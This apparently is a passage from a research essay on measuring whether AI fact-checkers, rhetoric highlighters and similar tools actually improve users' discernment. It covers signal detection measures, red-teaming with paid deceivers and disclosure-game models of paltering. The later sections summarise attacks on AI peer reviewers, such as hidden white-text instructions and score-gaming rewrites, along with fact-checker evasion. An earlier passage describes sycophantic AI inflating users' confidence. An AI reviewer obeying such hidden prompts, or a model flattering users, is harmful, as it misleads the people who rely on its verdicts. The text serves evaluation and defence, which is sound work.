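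Readers often rate claims on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, explain how to use these ratings. On a 7-point scale, the analyst first counts only ratings of 7 as acceptance and calculates H and F. If a reader gave a 7 to 5 of 20 true claims and 2 of 20 false ones, H is 0.25 and F is 0.10. The analyst then counts 6s and 7s, then 5s and above, and so on down the scale. Plotting H against F for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. Guessing produces a straight diagonal line, and the better a reader tells true claims from false ones, the further the curve bows above that line.

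The area under this curve, or AUC, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discernment. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A d′ of 0.78 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a reader who rates every claim one point lower gets the same AUC, as long as the scale has room for the lower ratings.

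Both d′ and AUC need enough claims. If someone accepts every true claim, z(H) is infinite. Analysts commonly avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of accepted claims and 1 to the total before calculating each rate. But with only two true claims, this turns a perfect hit rate into 2.5/3, or 83%, so the correction can affect d′ more than the reader's ability does.

### The trouble with average ratings

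Guay and colleagues measure discernment as the gap between average ratings of true and false claims. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object that this gap also depends on how people use the scale. For example, Higham once taught in Canada, where the average undergraduate essay got about 70%, and marked a first batch of British essays by the same standard. In Britain 70% is a first-class mark, so Higham re-marked the essays to average about 62%, without changing his opinion of them.

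Higham and colleagues showed that a stricter standard can lower one average more than the other and so change the gap between them. They modelled readers for whom the true and false curves lay one standard deviation apart, and changed only how the readers used a 7-point scale. Readers who spread their ratings over the whole scale produced a gap of 1.00 between the averages. More sceptical readers produced a gap of 1.18, and readers who gave mostly 1s and 7s produced one of 2.18. The AUC varied by only 0.02 across the three models.

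The same problem affects simple acceptance rates. Readers who accept 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones have a gap of 30 points, as do readers who accept 95% and 65%, but d′ is 0.78 in the first case and 1.26 in the second. d′ differs because acceptance is harder to raise near the top of the range. Going from 70% to 95% takes a step of 1.12 standard deviations along the bell curve, whereas 40% to 65% takes only 0.64. A tool that moved readers from the first pair of rates to the second would have a balance of zero even though it improved their discernment.

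The error can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose credulous readers accept 92% of true claims and 73% of false ones, and a tool makes them cautious enough to accept only 65% and 35%. The gap grows from 19 points to 30, so b₃ is +11, but d′ stays at about 0.78. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, these readers now accept about 257 fewer true claims and 19 fewer false ones.

Higham and colleagues found a real case in a study of Bad News, a game meant to teach people to recognise fake news. After playing, 1,216 people gave lower ratings to both true and fake posts, but ratings of the fake ones fell more. The original researchers took this as better discernment. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data, AUC barely moved, from 0.82 to 0.83, while a measure of scepticism more than doubled.

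I would not discard b₃ on these grounds, since it counts changed beliefs, and a builder has good reason to care about those.

The signal detection measures also have limits. The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, and AUC works best when people give ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. A change in c doesn't prove that readers have moved their threshold, because, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note, an intervention that makes every claim seem less true produces the same numbers. It makes sense to report b₃ for the effect on beliefs and d′ or AUC for the effect on skill, and to be suspicious of any tool that improves only b₃.

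### How well people do without a tool

A builder also needs to know how much room there is for improvement. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers had found false. People rated the true news as more accurate in 298 of 303 comparisons, and the average difference was large, at 1.12 standard deviations. Their errors were slightly bigger on true news than on false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news.

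If so, a tool that only warns people about falsehoods addresses the smaller problem. However, the result depends on which headlines researchers choose. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims they can clearly refute. In three of the papers, people judged headlines that came directly from news outlets and had just been published. Discernment was lower than average in those studies, and people leaned towards believing too much. A highlighter that will run on the day's news should therefore be tested on fresh stories as well as famous hoaxes. Asking people to rate accuracy may also make them more careful than usual, a problem that field trials can avoid.

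Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference in discernment between news that suited people's politics and news that didn't, but people were much more sceptical of the unwelcome news. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng call this difference in thresholds myside bias. They measure it as the difference between the threshold, c, for welcome claims and that for unwelcome claims.

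Suppose a reader accepts 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones when the claims suit their politics, but only 50% and 20% when they don't. Their d′ is 0.84 for both kinds of claim, but c is −0.42 for welcome claims and +0.42 for unwelcome ones, and the difference of 0.84 is their myside bias. If a tool removed this bias without changing d′, the reader would accept about 66% of true claims and 34% of false ones, whether or not the claims suited their politics. Before using the tool, they accepted an average of 65% of true claims and 35% of false ones, so a builder who didn't separate the claims by political slant would see almost no effect.

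Gawronski and colleagues therefore argue that an intervention can succeed without raising d′, but should never lower it. They also warn that results depend on what people are asked. In one study, American partisans were good at judging whether political claims were true, but when asked what they would share, they chose true claims no more often than false ones. A tool could improve its users' judgement without affecting what they share.

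### The dispute over inoculation games

The distinction between skill and suspicion has caused the most argument in the case of inoculation, or prebunking, which aims to help people recognise manipulation by first exposing them to a weak dose of it. The best-known example is Bad News, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player tries to win followers by spreading falsehoods, using six techniques that include impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. People have played it more than a million times. Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19, works in much the same way.

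In early studies, players rated headlines before and after a game, and generally trusted fake news less afterwards. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five of these studies with ROC curves and concluded that the games had mostly made people more sceptical of all news. In one group of 96 players, AUC went from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance. Their response bias, on a scale from −1 (accepts everything) to +1 (rejects everything), rose from 0.07 to 0.24.

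Some results seemed to favor the games but had other possible explanations. In the largest dataset, with 13,564 players, AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that the researchers had invented the false headlines, whereas the true ones had been covered so widely that players gave them nearly the highest possible rating before playing. In a study of Go Viral!, players were better at telling true headlines from false ones a week later, but so were people who had played Tetris. The follow-up test used different headlines, which may have been easier.

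Seabrooke and colleagues then re-examined an Indian study with an unusually large improvement. The original researchers had shown every participant one set of headlines before playing Bad News and another set afterwards, so an easier second set could have produced the gain. Seabrooke's team recruited 150 Indian nationals and swapped the sets for half of them. They found no significant change in discernment or response bias. But people who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either, so the order alone can't explain the earlier result. The new experiment was also too small to rule out a slight benefit.

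The researchers behind inoculation have since reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*). They found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. This directly contradicts the earlier reanalysis, which covered far fewer experiments.

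Stafford found the new analysis rigorous and became more inclined to think that inoculation works, but cautioned that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group and so might share a flaw that more data wouldn't remove. For instance, if the false headlines all carried obvious signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a separate analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, supports the critics. It found that inoculation and media-literacy training made people stricter but no more discerning. Paying people for correct answers did improve discernment, which suggests that some had ability they weren't using.

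Leder, Schellinger and colleagues tried to improve inoculation games by adding exercises with feedback, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary, one of their experiments found a very small gain in discernment (0.06 standard deviations) among people who did the exercises after playing Bad News. People who only played the game showed no gain and a larger shift towards scepticism.

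Whether inoculation works is still unsettled, but the dispute shows how easily the choice of claims can decide a result. The Indian study used two true headlines and six false ones in each test, so at any cut-off a participant's hit rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The builder of a rhetoric highlighter could make a similar mistake by testing it on false articles full of loaded language, which it is designed to catch. The test set should also include false articles in sober prose and true ones in heated prose. Half the participants should see each set of claims first, and a control group should take both tests without the tool.

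### From accurate tools to discerning users

An AI tool can be accurate without making its users more discerning. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) gave people fact-checks written by an early version of ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when it expressed uncertainty about them.

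Current models make far fewer such mistakes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how accurate a fact-checker would be today. It is still a useful example of what a builder would miss by measuring only the model's accuracy. Readers have to interpret every verdict, and they may take "unsure" as mild support for the claim.

Sending people to look for evidence themselves can also mislead them. Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found across five experiments that people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. These experiments predate the AI-written answers now shown above search results, and a tool that finds better sources might reverse the effect. But the fact that a "check this claim"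 button encourages research isn't enough to show that it helps.

A tool may also help people while they use it but leave them no better, or even worse, without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news items (a headline with an image) were real or AI-generated, discussed each item with a chatbot that used GPT-4o and web search, and judged it again. They then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by an average of 21% with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week, performance on the new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

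The immediate gain probably overstates the benefit. Before the study, Rani and colleagues tested the AI on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so participants who simply deferred to it would have done very well.

The later decline is worrying, but the sample was small and participants judged only four new items per session. The decline was also concentrated in fake items, and accuracy on those alone can't show whether people became worse at spotting fakes or more willing to accept everything. A builder who repeats this kind of study should calculate d′ and c for the unaided judgements and compare them with those of people who never had the tool. A decline matters less for a highlighter that is always on than for a chatbot that people consult once a week.

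Some tools leave users more confident without making them more accurate. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how this can happen even to someone who reasons well. A sycophantic AI picks examples that fit what the user already thinks. A user who treats them as a fair sample of the evidence becomes more confident with each one, even though the AI would have found similar examples if the user's view were wrong.

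Suppose a user is trying to work out the rule behind a sequence of numbers and can't decide between a narrow rule and a broad one. The AI offers an example that fits both. A fairly chosen example would be twice as likely if the narrow rule were correct, because that rule allows fewer sequences. After three such examples, the user's odds on the narrow rule have risen from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. But if the AI chose the examples because the user had mentioned the narrow rule, they are no evidence for it.

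Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with this kind of rule-discovery task. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery of the rule and inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People who got examples drawn without bias from the true rule discovered it about five times as often.

Neither d′ nor AUC would reveal this kind of harm. If a tool makes people more certain of everything they already believed, true or false, the order of their ratings stays the same and so does the AUC. The tool can even look helpful, because the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims can grow, as it did for the modelled readers who gave mostly 1s and 7s. Builders can detect the problem by asking users how likely each claim is to be true and checking those probabilities against the answers. Of the claims that users call 90% likely, about nine in ten should be true.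 If the figure is seven in ten with the tool and eight in ten without it, the tool has made its users more overconfident, however well they rank the claims.

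## The case for testing with people paid to deceive

Few of the tests described so far involve anyone who has studied the tool to beat it. Once many people rely on a fact-checker or a highlighter, advertisers, campaigners and fraudsters will have good reason to learn how to beat it, and its average performance in ordinary use is weak evidence of how well it will work against them.

Suppose a citation checker catches 95% of the misquotations in ordinary news articles, and the 5% it misses all come from paywalled papers, which it can't open. A deceiver who discovers this can misquote a paywalled paper every time, and the checker will catch none of it. The 95% score measures how well the checker catches careless writers' mistakes, not how well it catches someone who deliberately picks misquotations it will miss.

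Security engineers deal with this problem by red-teaming, which means paying people to attack a system before real attackers do. For a reasoning tool, people motivated to deceive take the role of the attackers.

### Using the tool and working against it

Some deceivers will use the tool themselves. They might ask an argument assistant to find the weak points in their case for a false claim, or run a misleading draft through a rhetoric highlighter and rewrite whatever it marks. Their readers may not have the tool.

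Some people will try to mislead readers who use the tool. They can write falsehoods that it doesn't flag, get it to flag true claims, or, if it depends on ratings from its users, rate dishonestly. A test that counts only the falsehoods that slip through will measure how evasion helps false claims succeed, but it will miss how flags on true claims make those claims less successful. For example, a company that sells a dangerous product can protect itself by getting the tool to flag an accurate report about the danger, without convincing anyone of a falsehood.

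A tool can withstand one of these threats and fail against the other, so each needs its own test. Neither test covers attacks on the tool's reputation. Forethought expects public figures who score poorly on a reliability tracker to have an incentive to call it unreliable, and perhaps to set up rival trackers.

### Designing the test

The design uses the same four groups as a matched-claims test, but people paid to deceive argue for the false claims. To test the first threat, the builder gives the tool to the advocates. To test the second, the builder gives it to the readers and tells the advocates that the readers have it. The builder should randomly assign who argues for the true claims, since otherwise the deceivers may just be better writers.

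Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used much of this design in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people online. Some took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while others earned money by talking them into a particular answer in a live chat. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. When the persuader was human, they gave the answer he or she argued for 85% of the time if it was right and 35% if it was wrong.

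The prizes need to be large enough to make people try. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), persuaders earned $15 an hour plus $1 for each success, and their bonuses averaged 55 cents. Someone selling a fake cure stands to gain far more. Competition can also help. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes contests in which people write plausible claims that a fact-checker will get wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ranked experienced debaters on separate leaderboards for arguing the right and the wrong answer.

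Judges must not know who is honest, but small clues can reveal it. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they held back the speeches until both debaters were ready. Judges also learn from experience. The AI persuaders in Liu and colleagues' study became less persuasive over repeated questions, so a builder should bring in new judges regularly. Test judges may be warier than ordinary readers if they know that half the advocates are lying. The builder should tell judges the right answers at the end.

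Deceivers shouldn't be able to win by turning the false claim into a true one. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to reword claims to fool fact-checking software, with an automatic check that each new version kept the original meaning. Removing the check during drafting made the software's verdict change slightly more often (43.3% instead of 42.1%). But the share of claims that counted as valid attacks fell from 36.6% to 23.1%, because many of the new versions no longer made the same claim. In a test with people, someone who doesn't know the verdict should check whether the deceiver's version still means the same as the original.

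Every advocate should get the same fixed budget of hours, money and attempts. Almost any tool will fail against someone with unlimited resources, so it is more useful to know how much deception an advocate can achieve with a given budget.

The builder should report each group's average success and also the worst case, such as the success of the best deceiver. Other deceivers can copy a method that works, so the average may understate what the tool will face after release. However, the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the best deceiver's true success. Suppose twenty deceivers are equally good, each able to persuade half of all readers, and 25 judges score each one. The top scorer will typically appear to persuade about 69% through luck alone. The builder can correct for this by showing the top scorer's work to new judges and reporting only the new judges' verdicts.

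### Time to practise

Deceivers outside a trial can try something, see whether it works and try again. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Its figures are the share of readers each group persuades.

| | Without the tool | With the tool, first attempt | With the tool, after ten practice rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advocates | 60% | 66% | 66% |
| Deceivers | 50% | 47% | 58% |
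| Balance | | +9 points | −2 points |

At first, honest advocates do 6 points better with the tool and deceivers do 3 points worse, so its balance is 6 − (−3) = +9. After ten rounds of practice, deceivers do 8 points better with the tool, and the balance falls to 6 − 8 = −2. A builder who tested only first attempts would release a tool that ends up helping false claims slightly more than true ones.

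The example assumes that practice without the tool makes no difference. In a real test, the groups without the tool must practise too, because practice itself may make people more persuasive. If practice alone had taken the deceivers from 50% to 54%, the tool would account for only 4 points of their final success and the balance would be +2. Honest advocates should also have the chance to practise, although in real life they may have less reason to. The builder could report the balance both with and without their practice.

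Detecting that the balance fell takes far fewer judgements than telling whether it ended above or below zero. By the same calculation as for matched claims, a builder needs about 650 independent judgements for an 80% chance of detecting the deceivers' rise from 47% to 58%, but would need about 78,000 to distinguish a balance of −2 from zero. A builder can therefore realistically expect to learn that practice removed most of the tool's advantage, but not whether a little of it is left.

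The best evidence that practice matters comes from AI reviewers, which are programs that read and score scientific papers. Some conferences have started to try them. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) used an AI to revise papers so that AI reviewers would score them higher. The AI could change how a paper presented its work, but not the experiments, figures, proofs or results. They counted an attempt as successful if the score rose by at least one point out of ten.

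| Method | Success against Claude Sonnet 4 | Success against Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite, after one round of reviews | 30% | 28% |
| Repeated revision, with no aim of gaming the reviewer | 53% | 42% |
| Repeated revision, with tactics chosen from the reviewer's comments | 87% | 73% |

The single rewrite follows a method from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which had already shown that cosmetic changes could raise the scores AI reviewers give. Repeating the rewrite raised scores further, and choosing tactics in response to the reviews added about as much again or more. In one case, a reviewer criticised a paper for using only two datasets. The revised paper used the same two but described them as complementary, and the reviewer listed this as a strength.

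Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, out of a maximum of eight. Scores for papers with real gaps in their experiments levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5 out of ten. Ou and colleagues also found diminishing returns when they varied the number of rounds from one to ten. If deceivers in the invented example improved in the same way, the balance would reach zero well before the tenth round, and even a short practice period would reveal much of the problem.

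Limiting access to the tool may not stop people from practising attacks. Ou and colleagues refined their claims against a substitute fact-checker, and the refined claims still fooled three other systems. A builder who watches for suspicious use may therefore see nothing until someone submits a finished attack.

### Published attacks on three kinds of tool

The three fact-checking systems in Ou and colleagues' study search the web for evidence and then judge whether a claim is true. The researchers took 1,642 real claims, about half of them true, and reworded them to disrupt the search or confuse the reasoning. One system's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7%, not much better than tossing a coin. The other two lost about 15 points each.

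These systems rely on fairly old models, and current ones may do better. The accuracy figures also combine errors on true and false claims. Ou and colleagues measured the software's verdicts, not anyone's beliefs. A sentence convoluted enough to confuse fact-checking software may not persuade many readers, although the researchers had people check that the claims were readable.

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, depends on ratings. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. To avoid simply publishing whatever the largest group likes, the core of the system models each rating as a sum:

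rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for support from like-minded people. A note appears publicly only if its helpfulness passes a threshold, typically 0.40, which generally requires support from people who usually disagree. But the system infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a group of accounts can pose as people with opposing views and then all support the same note.

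In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues simulated this attack on real data from X. Fewer than ten extra ratings each pushed as many as 10.7% of the lower-scoring half of notes over the threshold. They estimated the cost at about $30 a note, nearly all for phone plans to verify ten accounts. Only about 1% of notes in the bottom quarter were vulnerable, and those with the very lowest scores were safe. A low score doesn't prove a note is false, so these figures measure how easily people can manipulate the ratings, not how often readers would be misled.

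Deceivers can also use ratings to bury accurate notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated raters who marked down every helpful note that leaned to one side. When these raters made up a fifth of the total, the share of that side's notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. The share of all notes that appeared would fall by only about half. When raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, as few as 5% marking notes down this way could have a similar effect.

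A fifth of the raters on X is more than 200,000 accounts, which would be expensive to fake, but sincere partisans might do the same thing for free. This also makes the attack hard to recognise. In real data, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that raters with opposing views help make published notes disappear. They may be removing bad notes or working together to suppress good ones.

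Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers with instructions that human readers can't see. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 manuscripts online with such instructions, for example in white text. The real number is probably higher, since authors can delete the instructions before making a paper public.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) added one hidden instruction to 898 papers and gave them to 12 AI models. With the instruction, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave at least 8 out of 10 to about 71% of the papers it had originally scored below 8, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so for fewer than 2%. A builder who tested one model and then switched to another could get a very different result. *Beyond Imitation*, published in October 2026, tested several AI review systems and found that inserted text still strongly influenced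 all of them.

None of these studies measures differential balance, because none compares how much honest and deceptive people gain. The rewriting that Yang and colleagues studied might help a sound paper as much as a weak one. The attacks show that motivated people can change these tools' verdicts, but a builder still needs to test honest groups to find out who benefits more.

### Weak recruits and failed attacks

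Critics can reasonably object that recruits will be less skilled and less determined than real adversaries. Weak deceivers can hide the difference between a good tool and a bad one. When Michael and colleagues used human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, this gap disappeared. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may not have been good enough at arguing or deceiving.

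Builders can narrow this gap by hiring people with relevant experience and giving them current AI models. Liu and colleagues didn't let their recruits use AI, but in another condition they replaced the human persuaders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The switch raised success by 3.5 points for right answers and 10.3 points for wrong ones, a balance of −6.8. A red team without AI would therefore have underestimated how easy it was to deceive people, even in 2024.

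Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Selvam and colleagues' simulation left out several of X's safeguards, including software that looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings. It also assumed that nobody else would respond. In practice, a newly published note attracts more ratings, which may lead to its removal.

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Ou and colleagues tried four older methods, such as swapping letters, on the fact-checker that had lost 25 points of accuracy. These succeeded 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 31% for the new method. Someone who had tried only the older methods might have concluded that the fact-checker was robust.

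If deceivers make 60 independent attempts and all fail, the builder can be 95% confident that similar attempts succeed less than about 5% of the time. This bound doesn't cover methods that nobody tried. The failures are stronger evidence that the tool works if the same people, with the same budget, often succeeded without it. If they persuade half of readers without the tool and almost none with it, the tool has at least stopped the methods these people know.

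### The risk of teaching attackers

A red-team exercise trains people to deceive, and a published report may train many more. The manuscripts Lin found suggest this worry is justified, since several contained identical or nearly identical instructions, apparently because authors were copying one another. But the manuscripts also show that people were attacking AI reviewers without help from a red team, and builders can't defend against an attack they don't know about.

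Selvam and colleagues handled the risk well. They worked with X's own staff, ran the attack only in simulation, and waited to publish until X had deployed a defence. X now recalculates a note's score using only the ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost from $30 a note to about $3,000.

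Some weaknesses have no quick fix. The ICLR conference treats hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct, but the edits that Yang and colleagues tested are ordinary academic writing and break no rules. The researchers published their findings because conferences were already adopting AI reviewers and needed to know how those reviewers fail. A builder who finds a weakness like this can describe it and report how often attacks succeeded, while keeping the most effective examples private for testing later versions.

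### Reporting the results

A report should describe the deceivers as carefully as it describes the tool. Readers need to know who they were, what they could earn, how long they practised, which AI models they had and how much they knew about the tool. The report should also give separate results for true and false claims, both the average and the worst case, and the number of failed attempts.

A report on such a test should name the threats and defences that the test left out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one type of attack and no defences. Selvam and colleagues also explain how their simplifications could skew the result. Leaving out safeguards makes the attack look easier than it is, while their approximate method of choosing ratings may make it look harder. They also disclose that four of them work on Community Notes.

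The date of the test and the version of the tool matter too, since the tool may change soon afterward. Selvam and colleagues used data from January 2025. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X has since added a second scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings. The earlier results may not apply to the new model.

A fair summary of the invented example might be that thirty experienced writers, each with a current AI model and a chance at a $500 prize, tried to mislead readers who were using version 2 of the tool. Over ten practice rounds, their success rate rose from 47% to 58%, compared with 50% without the tool. The balance fell from +9 points to about −2, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nobody tried to get true claims flagged.

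## The case for modelling how deceivers will adapt

Any test before release measures the methods deceivers use at the time, even if the builder pays them well and lets them practise. Once the tool is out, some of those methods stop working and others become more attractive. A publicist who used to invent statistics may start picking real ones that mislead, and another may decide that deceiving people is no longer worth the effort. Forethought expects most of the benefit of such tools to come from changes like these. If people know that lies will make them look bad, fewer will lie, which also helps readers who never use the tool.

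No experiment before release can observe how deceivers will adapt to the tool, but a builder can model it. The builder lists the methods open to deceivers, estimates what each one achieves when readers have the tool, and works out which one deceivers would choose. The builder then recalculates how much the tool helps true claims relative to false ones, assuming deceivers use that method.

### The switch to paltering

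Paltering means misleading people by selecting and arranging true statements. If a company has ten trials of a supplement and two are favourable, it palters by accurately describing those two and leaving out the rest. A tool that checks statements one at a time will find little wrong in such an account.

In an invented example, true arguments and fabrications each move readers' belief by 12 points, and paltering moves it by 8. Arguments that the tool flags have no effect on belief.

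| | Effect without the tool | Share the tool flags | Average effect with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| True argument | 12 | 5% (by mistake) | 11.4 |
| Fabrication | 12 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Paltering | 8 | 10% | 7.2 |

Before release, deceivers fabricate, because fabricating gains them 12 points and paltering only 8. In a test at that point, the tool lowers true claims by 0.6 points and false claims by 9.6, a balance of +9.0. But deceivers who know about the tool will switch to paltering, which now gains them 7.2 points, while fabricating gains only 2.4. False claims then lose only 4.8 points. The tool still favours true claims, but the balance falls to +4.2, less than half of what the test suggested.

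The example also shows which improvements are worth making. Deceivers switch to paltering once the tool catches more than 40% of fabrications, because fabrication then achieves less than the 7.2 that paltering does. If the builder raises the catch rate for fabrications from 80% to 99%, a test on today's fabrications will show the balance rising from +9.0 to +11.3, but after the switch the improvement has no effect because nobody is fabricating. Catching half of all paltering instead of a tenth would raise the balance after adaptation from +4.2 to +7.4. If the tool caught more than 70% of paltering, deceivers would go back to fabrication, and catching still more paltering would not help.

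Adaptation can also make a tool perform better in use than in its test. Suppose a campaign is worth the work only if it moves belief by at least 7.5 points. Paltering now moves it by only 7.2, so the campaigner gives up, false claims lose all 12 points, and the balance is +11.4.

Forethought imagines a world in which people use provenance tracing (following a claim back to its origin) and rhetoric highlighting by default, and politicians respond with subtler language. It still expects a strongly positive effect, because provenance is hard to fake and losing overt rhetoric is already a big gain. The result is similar in the invented example, but only because paltering is much weaker than fabrication there. If paltering also moved belief by 12 points, the balance after the switch would be just +0.6.

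### When silence gives the deceiver away

How well paltering works depends on what readers infer about the evidence they don't see. Economists study this with disclosure games, in which one side has information and chooses how much of it to reveal.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie, but may be vague. Suppose the seller labels a box "at least six apples". A buyer can work out that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same logic, a box without a label must be empty. Since buyers always assume the lowest number that fits the label, the seller does best to state the true number.

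Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer suspects that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant.

This result is encouraging for anyone building a citation checker. If the tool makes fabrication useless, it has roughly the same effect as Grossman's ban on lying. Readers who see only two trials could then assume that the other results were bad, and paltering would gain far less than 8 points. But the argument depends on several conditions that often don't hold for readers of news articles.

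Readers must be able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his basic model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Without that, silence is ambiguous. Suppose half of all products are dangerous, 60% of companies have run a conclusive safety study, and companies publish only good results. Out of 100 products, readers will hear nothing about the 50 dangerous ones or the 20 safe ones that nobody studied. A careful reader who hears nothing should therefore conclude that the product has a 71% chance of being dangerous. A company that is hiding a bad result gets more trust than it deserves, even though the reader has made no mistake.

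Readers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones, which is close to paltering. If the buyer has time for three results out of ten, the salesman gives the best three. A rational buyer concludes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, but still can't tell whether they are mediocre or terrible.

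*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment using a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen unless they got repeated feedback. A tool could supply some of the missing scepticism by listing the trials an article leaves out.

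Better information from a tool might leave readers worse informed overall. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when disclosing evidence is burdensome, because people may disclose less when their audience has other good information. For example, a scientist might not write a public explanation if a fact-checker seems likely to cover the subject. The paper doesn't find the same danger when the burdensome act is concealing or falsifying evidence. A builder should therefore ask whether the tool makes lying harder or only makes honest experts less likely to share what they know.

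### Misleading a judge who reasons correctly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even perfectly rational readers can be misled. In its example, a judge and a prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time, and decides which forensic tests to run and which questions to ask, but must report the full outcome honestly.

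The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty. That is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty.

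The judge reasons correctly from genuine evidence, knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Yet half the convictions are wrong, and the judge is right about only 70 defendants in 100. The judge would do equally well by acquitting everyone without looking at the evidence.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also apply the model to lobbying groups that fund studies to influence a politician. The tobacco companies Alexander describes did something similar when they paid for accurate research into other causes of disease. Even a calibration test would not reveal the problem, because the judge's 50% confidence is correct.

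A tool can still help by changing how much evidence readers demand. Suppose it leads the judge to convict only when guilt is at least 75% likely. If the prosecutor keeps the old investigation, every incriminating result still indicates only a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts nobody. A test with fixed evidence would show acceptance of true accusations falling from 100% to zero and acceptance of false ones from 43% to zero, for a balance of −57 points.

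But the prosecutor would not keep an investigation that no longer wins any cases. The best new one incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and only 10 innocent ones, so 30 of the 40 people it incriminates are guilty. Acceptance of true accusations returns to 100%, acceptance of false ones falls to 14%, and the balance is +29, so adaptation makes an apparently terrible tool a good one.

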